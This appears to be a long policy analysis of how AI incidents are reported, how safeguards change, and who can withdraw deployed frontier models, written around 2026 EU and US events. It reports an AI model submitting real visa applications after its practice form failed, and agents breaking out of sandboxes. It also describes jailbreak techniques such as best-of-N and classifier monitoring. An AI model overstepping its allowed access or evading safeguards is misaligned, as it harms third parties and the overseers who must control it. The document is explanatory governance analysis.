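The statement came shortly after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department website in May and August. The model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form and used that instead. The department processed none of the applications and said that its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government, though none of the laws above clearly required it to.

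OpenAI has set its own deadlines. On 16 September, it announced six more incidents and a disclosure procedure. Under that procedure, it will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving third parties generally follow a slower schedule. These cases are the most likely to cross a border, and the Medicare break-in would probably have been one. OpenAI may publish an early notice before it finishes investigating such a case, but it hasn't committed to a deadline for doing so.

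Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. GovAI suggests a trial of "safe harbours", legal protections for developers that report early and candidly. Regulators would have to limit these protections carefully, or a developer could escape the consequences of serious negligence by reporting it promptly.

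### What the AI Office asked next

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October, citing Euronews, that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The office had already questioned a wider group of developers about safety in August.

In a second round of questions in November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The replies arrived on 24 November. Regnier confirmed this the next day but refused to publish the number of incidents.

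Four months after the first disclosures, the regulator still had to ask two American companies which incidents had affected the EU.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

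Lawsuits could reveal more information, because American courts can order companies to hand over documents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions a lawsuit connected with Hugging Face in its tracker of OpenAI's incidents. The main US anti-hacking law is a poor basis for such a case because it requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission. Fischer and Presta argue that when an AI system acts by itself, there is no clear person to hold responsible. A victim might do better by claiming that the developer set up the test carelessly.

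### When someone else has the evidence

A victim may know about an attack without knowing who was behind it. According to GovAI, the public learned of the 2026 incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators. That variety suggests that mandatory reporting led to few of the disclosures.

Tracing an agent can require information from several companies in different countries. Suppose a clinic in Lyon finds that something has copied files from its server. Its logs show requests from an internet address that belongs to a cloud host in Virginia. The host can look up the customer using that address, but the customer might be a software company in Singapore that rents a model from a developer in California. The software company may have the agent's instructions, but perhaps only the developer knows whether the model has done the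 same thing elsewhere. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions, and rules about which data developers must preserve.

Even when everyone knows whose agent caused an incident, outsiders can't answer the most useful questions about it. Arnold and Llerena list several about the Hugging Face breach, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, whether the instructions pushed the agents towards breaking out, and how long OpenAI took to notice. Hugging Face couldn't answer these from its logs. OpenAI published a technical report and allowed METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, but GovAI finds that such investigations were too limited in scope to answer some important questions.

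For ordinary deployed models, the developer may be the one that lacks information. Suppose fraudsters find a phrase that makes the French bank's chatbot reveal account details, and they collect the data of 2,000 customers, some in São Paulo. The bank notices on a Monday morning. It would probably have to tell the French privacy authority within 72 hours. If the incident is major under DORA, the bank must also notify its financial supervisor by Tuesday morning at the latest. Brazil's privacy authority also expects a report within three business days.

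The bank doesn't have to report the leak under the AI Act, because a chatbot that answers questions about accounts isn't a high-risk system. AWS must tell the bank if it learns of a breach of the personal data it processes. It probably has nothing to report under NIS2, because its servers worked normally. Anthropic might have to report the leak under Article 55 of the AI Act if the leak is serious enough and the model contributed to it. But Anthropic has no access to Bedrock's logs and might never hear about the leak.

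If the same phrase also worked on chatbots at 40 other banks, each bank's supervisor would see what looked like a local data leak. None of these banks would have to tell the AI Office or the developer, which are best placed to recognise a flaw in the model.

The Code of Practice partly fixes this. Developers that sign it agree to make it easier for customers and others to report incidents to the developer or directly to the AI Office. A bank can also agree in its contract to tell the developer about certain failures, but it may hesitate to give a foreign company details of a leak while its supervisor is investigating.

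Evidence can also be lost during a delay. AWS keeps conversations with Claude Fable 5.2 for no more than 30 days, and OpenAI took about a month to tell Australia what it had found. If a developer took that long to warn a bank, AWS could have deleted the relevant conversations before anyone asked for them. The Code requires developers to keep their records of a serious incident for at least five years, but that doesn't preserve logs the developer never had.

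Governments could pass reports on to each other. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with countries outside the EU if they have a confidentiality arrangement with them. Under such an arrangement, the AI Office could have given the Australian government anything OpenAI had told it about the Medicare portal. Some American state laws, however, restrict what agencies may share from companies' assessments of their own internal use of AI. A warning sign in one of those assessments could stay with an Illinois state agency that has no power to act on it abroad.

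## Who can change a deployed model or its safeguards?

Suppose Anthropic does hear about the phrase that makes the French bank's chatbot reveal account details. It could train a corrected version of the model, with new weights. It could add a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the phrase. It could change its monitoring, for example by keeping conversations longer to find out who else uses the phrase. Or it could retire the faulty version, so customers have to move to another. How much of this Anthropic can do without help depends on how it delivers the model.

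| Change | Developer's own service | Copy that a cloud host runs | Weights that the customer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Developer | Developer trains them, host installs them | Developer may publish them, customer installs them |
| New classifier | Developer | Host, often using one from the developer | Customer |
| Monitoring and retention terms | Developer | Host, but the developer can make them a condition of access | Customer |
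| Retiring a version | Developer | Host, on its own timetable | Customer |

In all three cases the bank can also add its own filters.

### New versions and old ones

Developers normally release new weights as a new version with its own name, and business customers choose which version their software uses. AWS (2026) announced on 1 September that Claude Fable 5.1 was available on Bedrock. Before the bank's chatbot could use it, Anthropic had to train it, AWS had to install a copy, and the bank had to test it and change the model's name in its software, so any of the three could delay a fix delivered this way.

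This protects the bank from surprises, but it also means that a faulty version stays in use until customers switch or somebody retires it.

The same model can have two retirement dates because Bedrock gives longer notice of retirements than Anthropic does. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its own service on 19 February 2026, but the model was due to run on Bedrock until 28 April.

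The extra time helps a bank that has to test a replacement. If the old version has a safety fault, the extra time also keeps it in use longer, though a host can withdraw a model much faster in an emergency.

### The classifier that Anthropic trained with the US government

A developer can change a model's safeguards without changing its weights. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and is available only to approved partners. Anthropic could therefore respond to the US government's June 2026 restrictions on both models by changing a classifier, without retraining.

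The restrictions followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company worked with the government to train a classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

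The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This is a common problem when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every million coding requests are real attacks, and a classifier blocks 99% of the attacks and 1% of everything else. It would block 99 attacks and 9,999 harmless requests, so about 99% of the requests it blocked would be harmless. Anthropic can make the classifier less sensitive, but then it will miss more attacks.

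Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, and then to the cloud hosts. AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* told Bedrock customers to expect "even stronger guardrails". A programmer in Lyon could then have a harmless request blocked because of a concern raised in Washington. Anthropic's account mentions no government other than that of the United States taking part.

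A home government can evidently influence safeguards for foreigners without a law about safeguards. The US government controlled whether Anthropic could offer the model, and Anthropic brought it back with the same classifier for everyone. The government also influenced who could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. It approved access for a set of US organisations on 26 June, while Anthropic was still coordinating with it over partners abroad.

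However, this wasn't a rule the government imposed on foreign users. Anthropic doesn't say that officials ordered it to build the classifier, or whether they would have lifted the restrictions without it. Anthropic also applied one version worldwide of the watermark it linked to the EU's AI Act, so the practice isn't limited to American demands.

The classifier may also have made foreigners only slightly safer. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. An attacker blocked by Fable 5 could use one of those models instead, and the US government has much less influence over Moonshot than over Anthropic. It also might not act as forcefully over a flaw that exposed French bank customers, because its concern in June was national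 security.

The US government will probably have a say in later changes too. Anthropic voluntarily promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, tell it about significant jailbreaks (ways of getting around safeguards), and share the fixes so officials can test them. Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The score would depend partly on how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do that existing tools can't. The technique in the Amazon report would score low on that measure.

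### Thirty days of conversations

A classifier that checks each request separately can miss an attacker who keeps trying. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, the attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. Suppose a classifier stops 99% of attempts, and each attempt has an independent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

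$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

or 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. But a system that could see all 100 requests together would easily spot the pattern, whereas one that deletes each request immediately could not.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as one reason for a rule that took effect on 9 June 2026. Under the rule, Anthropic keeps prompts to Covered Models and the models' answers for 30 days, or longer if its automated systems flag them or the law requires it. Covered Models are those that Anthropic decides need extra safeguards because of their capabilities. The list began with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic has since added versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both.

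Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the policies "follow the model", so the rule applies on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as well as on Anthropic's own services. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that the policies also overrode earlier agreements that let some customers use Claude with zero data retention. A developer in California therefore changed the terms on which a French bank could buy a service from AWS, and no government had asked it to. To avoid the new terms and still use Claude, the bank had to stay with an older model.

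The change on Bedrock went further in June than it does now. To use Fable 5, a customer had to agree to share its data with Anthropic, and AWS warned that the data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". But Anthropic said in a support article that data from Bedrock stayed in AWS. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, said both could be true if the files stayed on AWS's servers and Anthropic's reviewers read them there. That would have done little to reassure a European bank, because European privacy authorities treat remote reading from the United States as a transfer.

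### What customers objected to

One German user called the rule a "deal breaker", according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*. A healthcare user had an AWS contract that allowed it to process patients' data, but didn't know whether it could get one with Anthropic. These are individual Reddit comments, but the legal work they describe was real, because Anthropic would become another company handling the customer's data. A regulated business would have to amend contracts, update its records and check its legal basis for each use.

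Farris was angrier about the lack of warning. AWS introduced the sharing setting when it launched the model, so security teams had no time to prepare. Anyone with the right access key could turn on sharing for a whole account. AWS had a way for organisations to block this, but Securosis found that it hadn't published the instructions when it announced the launch.

He also worried that the US government could use the CLOUD Act to get the data from Anthropic. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the Act already applied to AWS. The larger change was that the conversations would be kept for 30 days, so there would be data to hand over.

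Anthropic lost some business because of the rule. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, refused to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its secret questions. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule could hurt its business if competitors didn't adopt a similar one.

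AWS later replaced the sharing arrangement with the current one, under which Anthropic receives no conversations. AWS now calls the old setting "legacy" and says Bedrock doesn't share content with developers "today". It is unclear from that wording whether Anthropic received any conversations during the three days in June before the suspension.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

By 1 September Anthropic had announced a broader redesign, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that EFS keeps the monitoring but lets the customer store its conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. An automated system scans a rolling window of these conversations for signs of serious misuse, such as cyberattacks or stolen passwords. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it alerts the customer, whose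 own staff investigate, so no one at Anthropic has to read the conversations.

Anthropic worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as systemically important to the global financial system. Together, these customers got a term changed within three months. Most of the companies Anthropic names are large and American, although a French bank could benefit from the same design.

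EFS entered public beta in November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). It is open to eligible organisations on Anthropic's own platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry "coming soon" (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the host operates the safeguards and the data never leaves the host's environment. Each alert is a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or answers, so a security team has to look up the conversations in its own storage.

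While EFS is being introduced, Anthropic lets some customers use Fable with no retention. On Bedrock this exception lasts until 31 December 2026, according to AWS. The real-time classifiers still work for these customers, but they aren't covered by the monitoring across requests that Anthropic considered necessary in June. Anthropic can withdraw the exception and offers it only for a customer's "internal business applications", so a public chatbot like the French bank's doesn't obviously qualify.

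EFS could help a French regulator. If the bank keeps the conversations in its own account, the regulator can demand them from the bank instead of from an American host. However, the alerts go to the customer, who may be the one misusing the model. Limiting the programme to eligible organisations should reduce that risk, but a criminal could still take over a respectable company's account.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

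On 19 August, shortly before Anthropic announced EFS, OpenAI previewed a similar system called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. The new system looks for patterns across related interactions, whereas OpenAI's existing checks for zero-retention customers looked at each interaction separately.

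| | Anthropic's EFS | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where conversations are kept | The customer's cloud storage | The customer's storage, or OpenAI's in encrypted form |
| Who gets an alert | The customer | The customer, while OpenAI gets the category and severity |
| Review by the developer's staff | Not required | None, unless the law requires it |
| Status in late 2026 | Public beta for eligible organisations | Documented as an option for approved API customers |

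The second row shows the most important difference for safety. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that OpenAI can use the category and severity to decide whether to act against a customer. OpenAI can therefore respond even when the customer ignores an alert, but it has to judge the case without seeing the conversations. The customer can then appeal and may choose to share them as evidence.

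OpenAI had planned to start the rollout in September, and its API documentation now includes the system. The documentation also lets OpenAI, much like Anthropic, make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers with written notice. OpenAI can also keep conversations that its classifiers flag, and have people read them, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. So neither company promises that a customer can always use its best models with nothing retained.

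Both systems also require software to read the conversations. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes a promise that employees can't see the data from a promise that the company's systems can't. When the paper appeared, neither company had published an independent audit or the exact criteria for an alert. OpenAI has since produced a technical white paper, but a bank still has to trust that the software looks only for what the developer describes.

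### What does EU law require when a model changes?

The AI Act doesn't require the provider of a general-purpose model to get permission before updating it, but the provider must keep its technical documentation and the information it gives to companies that build on the model up to date. If a new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests, those companies can reasonably expect the provider to explain the new limitation.

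A provider of a model with systemic risk must also keep assessing and reducing those risks. Developers that sign the Code of Practice write a report for the AI Office explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. If they plan a change that would seriously undermine that reasoning, they must redo the assessment and update the report before releasing the change. A developer could therefore usually add a classifier quickly, because that makes the model safer, but might have to do a lot of work before removing one.

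A new version doesn't necessarily count as a new model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run is part of the same model's lifecycle. If Anthropic made a new version of Claude from an existing pre-training run, it would update the model's current documents instead of writing new ones.

The French bank could have more work than the developer. Suppose it built a credit-scoring system on Claude. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply in December 2027, the bank will have to repeat its conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't plan for it and it affects whether the system complies, or if it changes the system's purpose. A new model could easily count if it scored applicants differently.

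The bank could avoid this for a while by staying with the old version. Once that version's retirement is announced, the bank has only the notice period to test a replacement and, if necessary, repeat the assessment. Bedrock's six months might be enough, but Anthropic's own 60 days would be very tight. An American company's retirement schedule can therefore determine when a French bank has to redo its compliance work under European law.

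### Why fixes don't reach open-weight copies

A downloaded model is a set of files, and running it doesn't require a connection to the developer. If Alibaba found a dangerous flaw in one of its Qwen models, it could train and publish a better version and correct the model on its own service. But it couldn't change the files on the French bank's servers, and it might not know that the bank had them.

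Someone at the bank would have to hear about the new version, download it, test it and install it. The bank might have reasons to wait. If it had fine-tuned the old version on its customer-service records, it would have to repeat that work on the new weights. And if the new version refused more requests, the bank's customers might get worse service.

Safeguards outside the weights don't come with a download unless the developer publishes them too. OpenAI publishes some open-weight classifiers, called GPT OSS Safeguard, but whoever runs the model has to choose to install them. Monitoring doesn't come with the weights either. When AWS's classifiers flag a conversation with one of OpenAI's proprietary models on Bedrock, AWS keeps it for up to 30 days, but it exempts OpenAI's open-weight models from this rule. Anthropic could impose its retention terms on AWS because AWS needed Anthropic's permission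 to sell Fable 5. A developer that publishes its weights under a permissive licence has already given that permission, so it can't use it to impose terms on a host.

When some companies don't install a corrected model, the remaining risk depends on the flaw. Suppose 1,000 companies run a model that sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, and 900 of them install the corrected version. Most patients are safer. But if the flaw is that the model helps people write malicious software, an attacker can keep using the old version even after those 900 companies update.

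Cloud hosts can help with the first problem. A host that sells access to an open-weight model can install the new version once for all its customers, or stop offering the old one. A government could order the host to do either within that government's jurisdiction. The order wouldn't change copies customers had already downloaded to their own machines.

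## Who can shut a deployed model down?

If nobody has a fix ready, the French bank can take its own chatbot offline within minutes. If the chatbot is leaking account details, the French privacy authority can also order the bank to stop using personal data in it, which would have much the same effect. Neither step affects other businesses that use the same model. Stopping the model for everyone requires the cooperation of whoever runs the copies. In June 2026, one letter from the US government was enough to get two of Anthropic's models stopped for everyone.

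### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Soon afterwards, the US government learned of the Amazon report about getting around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

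Americans could still lawfully use the models, but Anthropic cut them off because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but not their nationality. Anthropic may also never learn who is using its models through another company's software. Even a check that caught 99.9% of 100 million foreign users would miss 100,000 people, and the government could treat each person's access as an unlicensed export.

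Anthropic could switch the models off on its own services without anyone's help. On Amazon Bedrock it had to ask AWS to revoke access "for all users in all regions". AWS posted a notice at 01:26 UTC, about four hours after the letter arrived, according to the copy in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). It was 3:26 on Saturday morning in Paris, so if the French bank had built its chatbot on Fable 5, the chatbot would have stopped working overnight, despite Bedrock's usual six months' notice. The bank could have switched to an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available, but Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check first whether a substitute met their contracts, testing procedures and industry rules.

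On 26 June, Lutnick partly relented, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use the model again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone.

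He withdrew the controls completely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Anthropic promised to restore it on the cloud hosts "as quickly as possible". Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) shows that it was also working on Bedrock on 1 July.

The U.S. attached conditions when it withdrew the controls. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments to detect and report security risks, disclose malicious activity involving the two models, and work with the government on releasing future ones. Anthropic calls these promises voluntary, but Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments. The export controls therefore led to a kind of incident-reporting duty that Congress had never enacted.

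### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick didn't explain in his first letter why the restrictions were necessary. An administration official told Axios that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had alarmed the government, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, went further, saying that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

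In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. Anthropic argued that if a finding like this justified recalling a model, no frontier developer could release anything. It didn't object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wanted a law that set out a fair and transparent process for using that power.

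Anthropic's position on the jailbreak looks stronger, partly because the company later found that weaker models could identify the same flaws. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the government had made its own assessment, according to S&P Global (2026). He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. The government hasn't published an assessment that would settle the matter.

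The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, a source familiar with the company told *Fortune* that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull Fable 5 and had not previously heard about a national security threat. *Politico* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw the model. Both accounts could be true if officials asked for a withdrawal without saying why.

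Some observers suspected the government was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the motive was punishment or extreme caution about national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) collects these reactions.

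The order was an odd way to deal with a jailbreak. An American criminal could use the technique as easily as a foreign one, and a foreign spy could use an American's account. Export law let the government keep Fable 5 from foreigners, and the model went offline for everyone only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. If Anthropic had been able to, Fable 5 would have kept running for Americans with the flaw unfixed.

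### Is using a model an "export"?

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because there is an unacceptable risk of its product reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Nvidia had received such letters about its chips.

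A rule about military intelligence in a few countries doesn't obviously justify keeping a model from a French bank. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the risk some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner.

Rozenshtein compares three candidates for what Anthropic was exporting: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

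The weights are the best fit because they are the technology itself, but someone who sends a prompt to Claude never receives them. A control on the weights would mostly affect foreign employees at Anthropic, perhaps including some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw. It could also affect Bedrock, because installing a copy on a server in Ireland sends the weights abroad. Anthropic might need a licence for that even if a French customer's prompt exports nothing.

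Some of the model's answers might also count as controlled technology. The export regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop or use a controlled product. Instructions for building certain hacking tools could meet that definition, but an explanation of why a customer's payment failed would not under any reading. Lutnick's letter named the two models but did not name any particular type of answer.

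The remaining candidate is access, which is the broadest and seems to be the one the order depended on. BIS's earlier opinions on remote computing weigh against it, since someone who uses a model over the internet doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. The House's vote to give BIS power over remote access also suggests that House members doubted BIS already had that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might defend its position by arguing that access to a model could amount to handing over the technology gradually. A rival can send the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation.

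The essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. Showing controlled source code to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's country. Showing object code doesn't, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source from it. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise shouldn't make every conversation with a model a controlled release. This seems right for an ordinary user but less convincing for a laboratory that sends millions of prompts to copy the model. Lutnick's order didn't distinguish between the two.

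Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, argues more broadly in the government's favor that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that they exist to govern things like frontier models, which have both civilian and military uses. That is a good reason for Congress to bring such models under the law, but it doesn't show that answering a prompt is already an export.

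Other laws don't offer an easy alternative. Sanctions law already covers some cloud services, but Congress excluded "informational materials" from the underlying statute, and Anthropic or its customers could argue that a chatbot's answers qualify.

Members of Congress from both parties also questioned the procedure. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), they asked Lutnick whether his department had carried out the consultation and public notice that the 2018 Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later testified that no other department had reviewed the order and that a letter of this type doesn't need such a review. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications, so a single shipment of chips can get more scrutiny than an order that switched off a model with, by Anthropic's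 count, hundreds of millions of users.

No court is known to have ruled on any of this. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). A week later the government lifted the controls, which left little for an injunction to stop. BIS's November 2026 chip rule doesn't treat remote access as an export either, so a second letter like Lutnick's would face the same objections.

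A company that receives such a letter still has to decide the same day whether to comply. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied within hours, because the penalties for being wrong were severe and a court case could have taken months. A legal power can therefore be very effective for a few weeks even if it might not hold up in court.

### Why servers in Ireland made no difference

The US government reached the models through Anthropic, an American company whose staff, offices and weights were within easy reach of American law. Server location didn't matter. AWS revoked access in every region, so even a bank with all its data in Ireland lost Fable 5.

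The order also barred foreign users inside the United States, such as a French engineer working in New York. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that, on the government's theory, an export can occur even when the model and the user are both in the United States. Accounts differ on whether the letter required a licence for an American in Paris, since Axios described it as also covering any location abroad. The difference had no practical effect, because Anthropic had cut off both the engineer and the American.

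AWS is American too, so we can't tell from this case what a foreign host would have done. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, and AWS acted at Anthropic's request. Anthropic could have made the same request of a French cloud company hosting the model, which would probably have agreed in order to keep Anthropic's business. If it had refused, Washington would have had less power over it than over AWS. The same letter to Mistral, a French developer, would have had much less force, even if Mistral's models were running on American servers.

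The European Commission had no part in the decision. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, called the risks from such models "a shared challenge" and said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". The Commission also saw the episode as another reason for Europe to rely less on foreign technology, according to *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Commission had no obvious legal way to keep Fable 5 running, because the AI Act lets it take a model off the European market but not force a developer to keep supplying one.

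The order also affected developers that received no letter. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for showing models to the government before release. On 26 June another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was first giving its new models to a small group of partners, and that it had told officials who they were. Mayer Brown mentions no export order against that company in its account.

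### Could the EU order a model off the market?

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (European Commission, *Article 93*). These powers have been enforceable since 2 August 2026. Although the Act calls this a request, a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

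Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes how the powers escalate:

1. The AI Office asks the provider for documents and information.
2. If these aren't enough, or the Act's panel of scientific experts raises an alert, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.
3. The office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.
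4. The Commission requests measures, the most severe being withdrawal or recall.

The Commission might be able to skip some steps. Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk, but its wording doesn't require one before restriction, withdrawal or recall, which only have to be "necessary and appropriate". The dialogue is optional too. A provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before a decision, though the Commission can act sooner in an urgent case.

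The Commission is likely to move slowly. The AI Office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Christoph adds that the unit in charge of the most powerful models is small and that few outside experts are qualified to evaluate those models.

| | US letter of June 2026 | Article 93 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the order | The developer | The model's provider |
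| Stated ground | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Breach of duties, or a systemic risk |
| Time to respond | None, since it took effect at once | Normally ten working days or more |
| Where it applies | Foreign nationals everywhere, but in practice everyone | The EU market |
| Use by early December 2026 | Once, for 18 days | No public order |

On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a journalist asked whether the Act gave the Commission any means to respond. Regnier answered, "We can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models," but said this was only for extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with particular incidents.

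The Commission has not publicly used the power since. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, from 2 December, describes only requests for information. The Commission sent the first on 24 August, and Cornelißen counts more than 30 recipients. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU, so he would probably have known about any stronger action, though not necessarily about a confidential dialogue with another company.

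Even if the Commission used Article 93, it could remove a model only from the EU market. If it ordered Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, the French bank would lose the model and its customer in São Paulo would lose the chatbot, but a Brazilian bank could keep using it. Anthropic could probably comply without a worldwide shutdown, since a company's billing country is much easier to check than a user's nationality.

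This limit protects other countries from a European decision they had no say in, but an attacker in one of those countries could still use the withdrawn model to break into a hospital's computers in Lyon.

Withdrawal also would not have stopped the break-ins that prompted Regnier's remark. Several of those agents were running in the developers' own tests, where there was no European customer to cut off. The Commission could have asked for better containment instead, if the Act covers such tests at all.

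### Where the off switch is

A government can order the developer to shut a model down, but who can stop a given copy depends mostly on who runs it.

| Delivery | Who can switch it off | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Stop it worldwide, in one country or for one customer |
| Copy that a cloud host runs | Host | Ask the host to revoke access |
| Private copy on a customer's servers | Customer | Ask, stop supplying updates, or sue |
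| Open weights | Everyone who has a copy, each for their own | Stop publishing the files |

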